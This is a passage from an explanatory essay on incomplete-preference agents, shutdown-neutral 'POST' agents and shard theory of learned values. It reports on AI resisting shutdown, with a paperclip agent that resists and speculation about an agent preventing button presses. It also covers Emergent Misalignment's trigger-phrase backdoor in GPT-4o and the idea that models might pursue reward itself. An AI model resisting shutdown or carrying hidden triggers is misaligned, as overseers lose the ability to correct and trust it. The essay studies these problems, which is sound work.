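Thornley had already attacked the underlying coherence arguments in February 2023. He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than it could have had. In the best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness is one of those conditions, so the theorem can't be a reason to expect an agent's preferences to be complete.

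The remaining concern is money pumps. Suppose an agent has A, prefers it to a slightly worse version, A−, and doesn't rank B against either. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off, but its preferences don't force it to. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−, and this wouldn't go against its preferences because it didn't prefer A− to B. Thornley rejects the premise that a capable agent's choices depend only on the options still ahead of it.

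Thornley also noticed a problem with Wentworth's 2019 rule of keeping what one has. An agent that follows it won't swap A for B even when it knows it could then swap B for A+, an improved version of A. The shared pizza example has the same problem, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+. Both sides therefore agree that the 2019 committee misses improvements it could get. Wentworth and Lorell want to complete the preferences, while Thornley would leave them incomplete and change the rule for choosing.

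Sami Petersen worked out such a rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent looks ahead, discards any plan that leads to something worse than another available plan would, and picks freely among the rest. If it has A and foresees offers of B and then A+, it will end up with either B or A+, not A. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. Replying to a reader, Petersen said the rule denies two premises of Wentworth and Lorell's argument, that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it gives up its default option only for something it prefers.

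The agent might still gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this won't happen if the agent knows which choices are coming or has beliefs about them. Some completion can occur when choices it hadn't imagined bring new options, but if the options fall into separate classes that the agent can't compare, at least one option from each class always remains open.

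Wentworth tentatively objected that this only moves completing the preferences to the start. The agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The shared pizza shows why this worry is reasonable. Petersen's rule would discard the plan of using every veto because the contract beats it, and the remaining plans may look a lot like contracts. This could be dangerous for shutdown, because an agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop people from pressing it.

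Petersen compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, it will predictably eat, but it might well choose the water next time. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal depends on the agent not minding which of the open options it gets, and that other conditions in the proposal are supposed to keep it away from the button. Petersen also pointed out that the results concern a single agent and don't rely on subagents who might collude. Wentworth suspected that a single agent would commit in advance to whatever such subagents would agree on, but said he had never worked through the math.

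### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, develops the proposal further. The agent has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time before shutdown. Where it has no preference, it chooses at random, whereas Wentworth's committee would keep what it had. Thornley then adds the premise that competent agents don't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another when they have no preference between them. For example, someone who likes all the flavors at an ice cream shop equally, or can't rank them, won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavor.

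Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short run with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of a longer run with 3. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at either length, but it has a 10% chance of the short run, with 0 paperclips, and a 90% chance of the longer run, with 2. An ordinary maximizer resists, because it expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips instead of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. It allows shutdown because that gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run is short and 3 instead of 2 if it is long. The argument works only if resisting loses the agent something.

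The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this approach gives up too much. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he considers a small grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to get three extra timesteps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about the length of its run presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. Thorstad compares it to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would be richer for not having paid, whether or not they go to jail, and who ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

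Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character wants $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing to pay is foolish because the owner prefers an intact windshield to a broken one, whereas Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one. This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly by its own standards, but it doesn't help a user who would have liked the extra coins, which is Thorstad's complaint.

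*Towards shutdownable agents*, updated in October 2026, shows that training can produce such gaps in preference at least to some extent. The researchers rewarded four language models less for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time. On new tasks, the models then varied their choice of shutdown time much more than models with ordinary training, and they still almost always picked the better piece of work for whichever time they chose. In a separate test, the models could accept lower scores at each shutdown time in exchange for a better chance of a later shutdown. They took this deal 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points less often when the deal offered little gain. The models chose from short written menus and could not rewrite their own preferences, so the experiments don't test Wentworth and Lorell's prediction that a more capable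 agent would complete its preferences.

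## Shard theory's account of learned, competing values, 2022 to today

Wentworth's committee members and moridinamael's subagents begin with their goals already in place. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of where such goals might come from. In this theory, human values consist of "shards", learned influences on decisions that are active in some contexts and not in others. In an interview with Pope, the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) introduced the theory as a view of AI alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

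### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who gets some juice. Hardwired circuits in the baby's brain respond to the sugar with a reward, and the reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. After enough repetitions, the baby has a simple reflex to grab and drink juice when it is in front of them.

Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, so it forms a rough model of the room, which may include juice that is out of sight. One day it happens to turn around and sees the juice, which triggers the reflex. The resulting reward also strengthens turning around when the baby's model places juice behind it. Over time the reflex grows into a set of responses tied to the concept of juice, called the juice shard.

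The baby also learns to plan, because predicting which movement will bring juice into view helps it get juice. The shard can then bid for plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that don't. *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, a critical summary LawrenceC published in December 2022, explains that these bids are themselves learned. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to produce plans with juice in them, the shard will learn to bring up that memory when it is useful. It isn't particularly likely to use a trick that the baby has never tried.

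In *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell guesses that the brain might reinforce every computation from the last 30 seconds except those already running just before that window. This rule would reinforce random twitches along with useful steps, but twitches don't reliably lead to more sugar, so at most they survive as tics. It would also reinforce many things that merely tend to accompany the reward. Udell therefore expects simple learners to end up with many values, none of which need be reward itself.

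Udell uses heroin as a test case. Most people know that it would activate their reward circuits very strongly, yet they avoid it, which would be hard to explain if reward were their goal. According to shard theory, they avoid it because they can foresee that a strong new heroin shard would push aside everything they care about now.

### Comparison with the simulation

In shard theory, as in moridinamael's simulation, several influences compete to steer one body and none of them is in charge. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, traces the theory to reinforcement learning and predictive processing (which treats the brain as a prediction machine), not to the simulation.

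Shards come from experience and can be poor guides to what will actually be rewarding, whereas moridinamael's subagents are set by hand and always accurate. The simulated point chooses only its next step, but a mature shard bids on whole plans. A simulated subagent exerts influence whenever it is unsatisfied, and the strength of that influence depends partly on the point's distance from the goal. The juice shard, by contrast, can lie dormant when juice is within reach but nothing calls it to mind, and a thought of juice can activate it even when the juice is across town.

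These differences matter when two goals conflict. Pope and Turner imagine a baby who turns toward the juice, then back toward a friendly adult, then toward the juice again. The baby gets neither, so they expect learning to weaken this dithering and favor plans that combine the two, such as fetching the juice and drinking it next to the adult. The simulated point in the smartphone run zigzags similarly, but the zigzagging never becomes less likely because nothing the point does changes its subagents. Pope and Turner say only that dithering should "generally" disappear, which allows for people who have been picking up their phones for years. Sotala's phone habit persists because it is occasionally rewarding.

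A shopper trying to eat less sugar illustrates the other advantage of planning. Suppose the shopper's health shard bids 5 and the sweets shard bids 2 at home, but the sweets shard's bid rises to 9 in the sweets aisle. A shopper who decides in the aisle will buy sweets, but one who decides at home can plan a route that avoids the aisle, so the bid never reaches 9. Udell describes drinkers who stay away from bars for this reason, but who may binge if something reminds them of alcohol anyway. The simulated point can't do this because it can't predict that a route will strengthen a subagent it would do better to avoid.

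### Are shards subagents?

Pope and Turner wrote that shards are "not full subagents" to stop readers from imagining a head full of little people. They said most shards optimize only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. When a reader asked whether this description also applied to a complicated shard with long-range plans, such as one for making money on the stock market, one of the authors guessed that even the most advanced shards wouldn't have private world models.

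Sotala was less sure, because therapies that work with "parts" often seem to bring up parts with their own picture of the world, and people remember different things when upset than when happy. He drew on a proposal by the neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy that when people choose between, say, an apple and a chocolate bar, the brain retrieves memories of how each one tasted and how they felt afterward. In this proposal, the memories sit in separate networks, which have to take turns because only a few "pipes" connect them to the neurons that weigh the evidence.

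If that is right, Sotala argued, each memory network is both a small world model and something like a shard. A memory that licking juice tastes sweet predicts what licking juice will do, while a memory of adults teaching the child to say "thank you" predicts nothing about juice. Udell's overview allows for both shared and separate world models. Shards that share the circuits for recognizing things share one world model, while a shard that has its own circuits for this has its own concepts, which affect behavior only when that shard is active. The disagreement is then about how much the circuits overlap, which someone could in principle measure.

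Sotala also objected to LawrenceC's claim that shards, unlike subagents, may be inactive most of the time and don't do their own planning. He replied that his subagents could be inactive too, and that the habitual ones did little planning either. LawrenceC agreed, explained that the contrast was based partly on Wentworth's committee, and said that Sotala's work was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models LawrenceC usually had in mind. LawrenceC still found the term "habitual subagent" odd because an agent ought to have goals, and Sotala said he had drifted toward using the terms "subsystems" and "parts" for the same reason.

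### How much of the theory was new

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought most of shard theory's claims were at least approximately true but almost none of the true ones were original, because earlier work on predictive processing and multi-agent models of mind had already described them. In Kulveit's view, the new vocabulary made that work harder to find, and a community that rewards people for renaming ideas has little reason to look for it. Kulveit did credit the theory with getting many more people, including some at AI companies, to think about the structure of human values.

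One reader pointed out that shard theory's bids closely resemble Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in his book *The Hungry Brain*. Regions of the lamprey's brain bid for actions such as fleeing or mating, much as in Sotala's model of the basal ganglia. The reader took the match as independent support for shard theory. It supports the general idea of competing bids, but not the theory's further claims, such as how bids attach to a learned world model.

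Kulveit considered the new claims the weaker ones, and singled out the claim that the genome can't directly specify most human values. The argument for it is that a concept such as death has no predictable location in a brain that learns its concepts, so genes can't attach a fear to it. Critics pointed to twin studies, which show that many attitudes are partly heritable. A defender of the theory answered that mathematical ability is also heritable, though presumably no gene contains any mathematics, and that genes could affect how brain regions learn without fixing what they learn. This reconciles the claim with heritability but doesn't answer Kulveit's own objection that evolution had built control circuits for hunger, temperature and the like long before the cortex, and could simply connect the newer areas to them.

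### From shards to rational agents

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, complained that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis. Ngo thought it mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics. The interesting question, in Ngo's view, was how simple heuristics combine into parts that pursue goals, and how those parts combine into something like a rational agent. For instance, someone might start out caring about particular people in particular situations and end up a strict utilitarian. Ngo said the theory's supporters were ignoring that question by insisting that shards weren't agents. Another commenter added that the theory starts with reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, which moves the original mystery inside the head without solving it.

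Turner denied ignoring the question but agreed that there was a substantial gap in the middle. Turner had always taken "a set of heuristics" to mean a pile of shallow statistical tricks, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking heuristics build up into intelligence. Turner had more to write but had burned out on explaining the basics to readers, some of whom said they had invented all this long ago. Turner had decided to get experimental results instead.

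Turner had been more specific in an exchange with Wei Dai, who asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become a utility maximizer. Turner thought many would. Suppose someone cares about dogs and diamonds, and the dog shard causes daydreams at work. The person does worse at work and ends up with fewer diamonds and less time and money for dogs. Both shards would do better under an arrangement that stopped the daydreaming, so they would agree to one if they had enough time and ability to change themselves. This is close to the contract that Wentworth and Lorell describe, but Turner expected the shards to reject any utility function whose foreseeable results they disliked. They wouldn't agree to fill the universe with things that only technically count as dogs and diamonds.

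Dai replied that shards might not be clever enough to foresee the results, and that competition could push AI systems to adopt a utility function before they were ready. A function that suited an AI's shards might also be bad for people. Udell's overview, though sympathetic to the theory, gives Dai's first worry some support. Udell suggests that shards look for a common rule that gives each of them what it wants in the situations it knows, much as philosophers test moral theories against their intuitions. Two rules could satisfy every shard equally well in those situations but recommend very different things in situations no shard has met, where foresight would matter most.

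The pseudonymous writer DragonGod doubted that people fit even Wentworth's committee. Its members have fixed utility functions, whereas human preferences change over time and carry different weights in different contexts. The shopper is a simple case. A defender of the committee could count "at home" and "in the aisle" as separate states, as Wentworth did with the two routes to New York. This works for a single shopper, but every new context adds states, and the committee soon becomes as complicated as the list of shards it was supposed to summarize. Adding states also doesn't help with values the person hasn't acquired yet.

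### Evidence from trained networks

The experiments Turner took up included *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a study of a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes with the cheese always in a five-by-five area at the top right. During training, going to the cheese and going to the top right therefore required nearly the same moves. If a network learns a single goal that fits its training, this one should have learned one of the two. Udell had predicted that a learner would pick up many such goals at once.

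When Turner and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to the point where the two routes split. They also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location. By changing a single value in one of these channels, they could often draw the mouse toward a spot they chose. They also measured how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. When they subtracted that difference, the mouse largely ignored the cheese and still headed for the corner.

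The maze study is fairly good evidence that training can produce more than one goal and that the situation affects which one guides behavior, but it is weaker evidence that shards are separate pieces of machinery. Each reward could instead adjust the whole network a little, so that one big circuit produces all the behaviors, and some studies of image-recognition networks suggest such an arrangement. The maze network's information about the cheese was redundant and spread over many channels. A mouse with two possible destinations also doesn't negotiate or plan to avoid temptation, so the study provides little evidence about the gap Ngo pointed out.

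In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes described in text. The more capable the model, the better a single utility scale fitted its choices, and the less often it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. One would expect this if shards gradually merge. But the models were answering a questionnaire, and a model could answer consistently there while other influences shape its behavior when it writes code or talks to an unhappy user.

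Jan Betley and colleagues found something closer to a shard in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the model seemed normal until the phrase appeared. Training had produced a broad influence on the model's behavior that one context activated, though the experimenters had built the link to that context into the training data. The shutdown experiments that Thornley's proposal inspired, updated in 2026, also suggest that training can shape which options a model has preferences between.

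Chain-of-thought models write out their reasoning before they answer. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks whether these admittedly imperfect records make it possible to re-evaluate a theory that people used to discuss in the abstract. The main reply calls shard theory a fairly good description of how current language models make decisions, and a better one of animals than of adult humans. Its author expects more intelligent and reflective models to become maximizers by default, and perhaps to pursue reward itself once they understand what reward is. The reply includes no transcripts to test these claims.

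The person who asked the question had long suspected that the most agent-like shards would eventually take over, and then noticed that LawrenceC lists this takeover as one of shard theory's own claims. A commenter under LawrenceC's summary had argued that the theory would still be true after a takeover, because the systems an agent uses to plan, evaluate and act would still be made of shards, even if someone found a simpler formula for what those systems do together.
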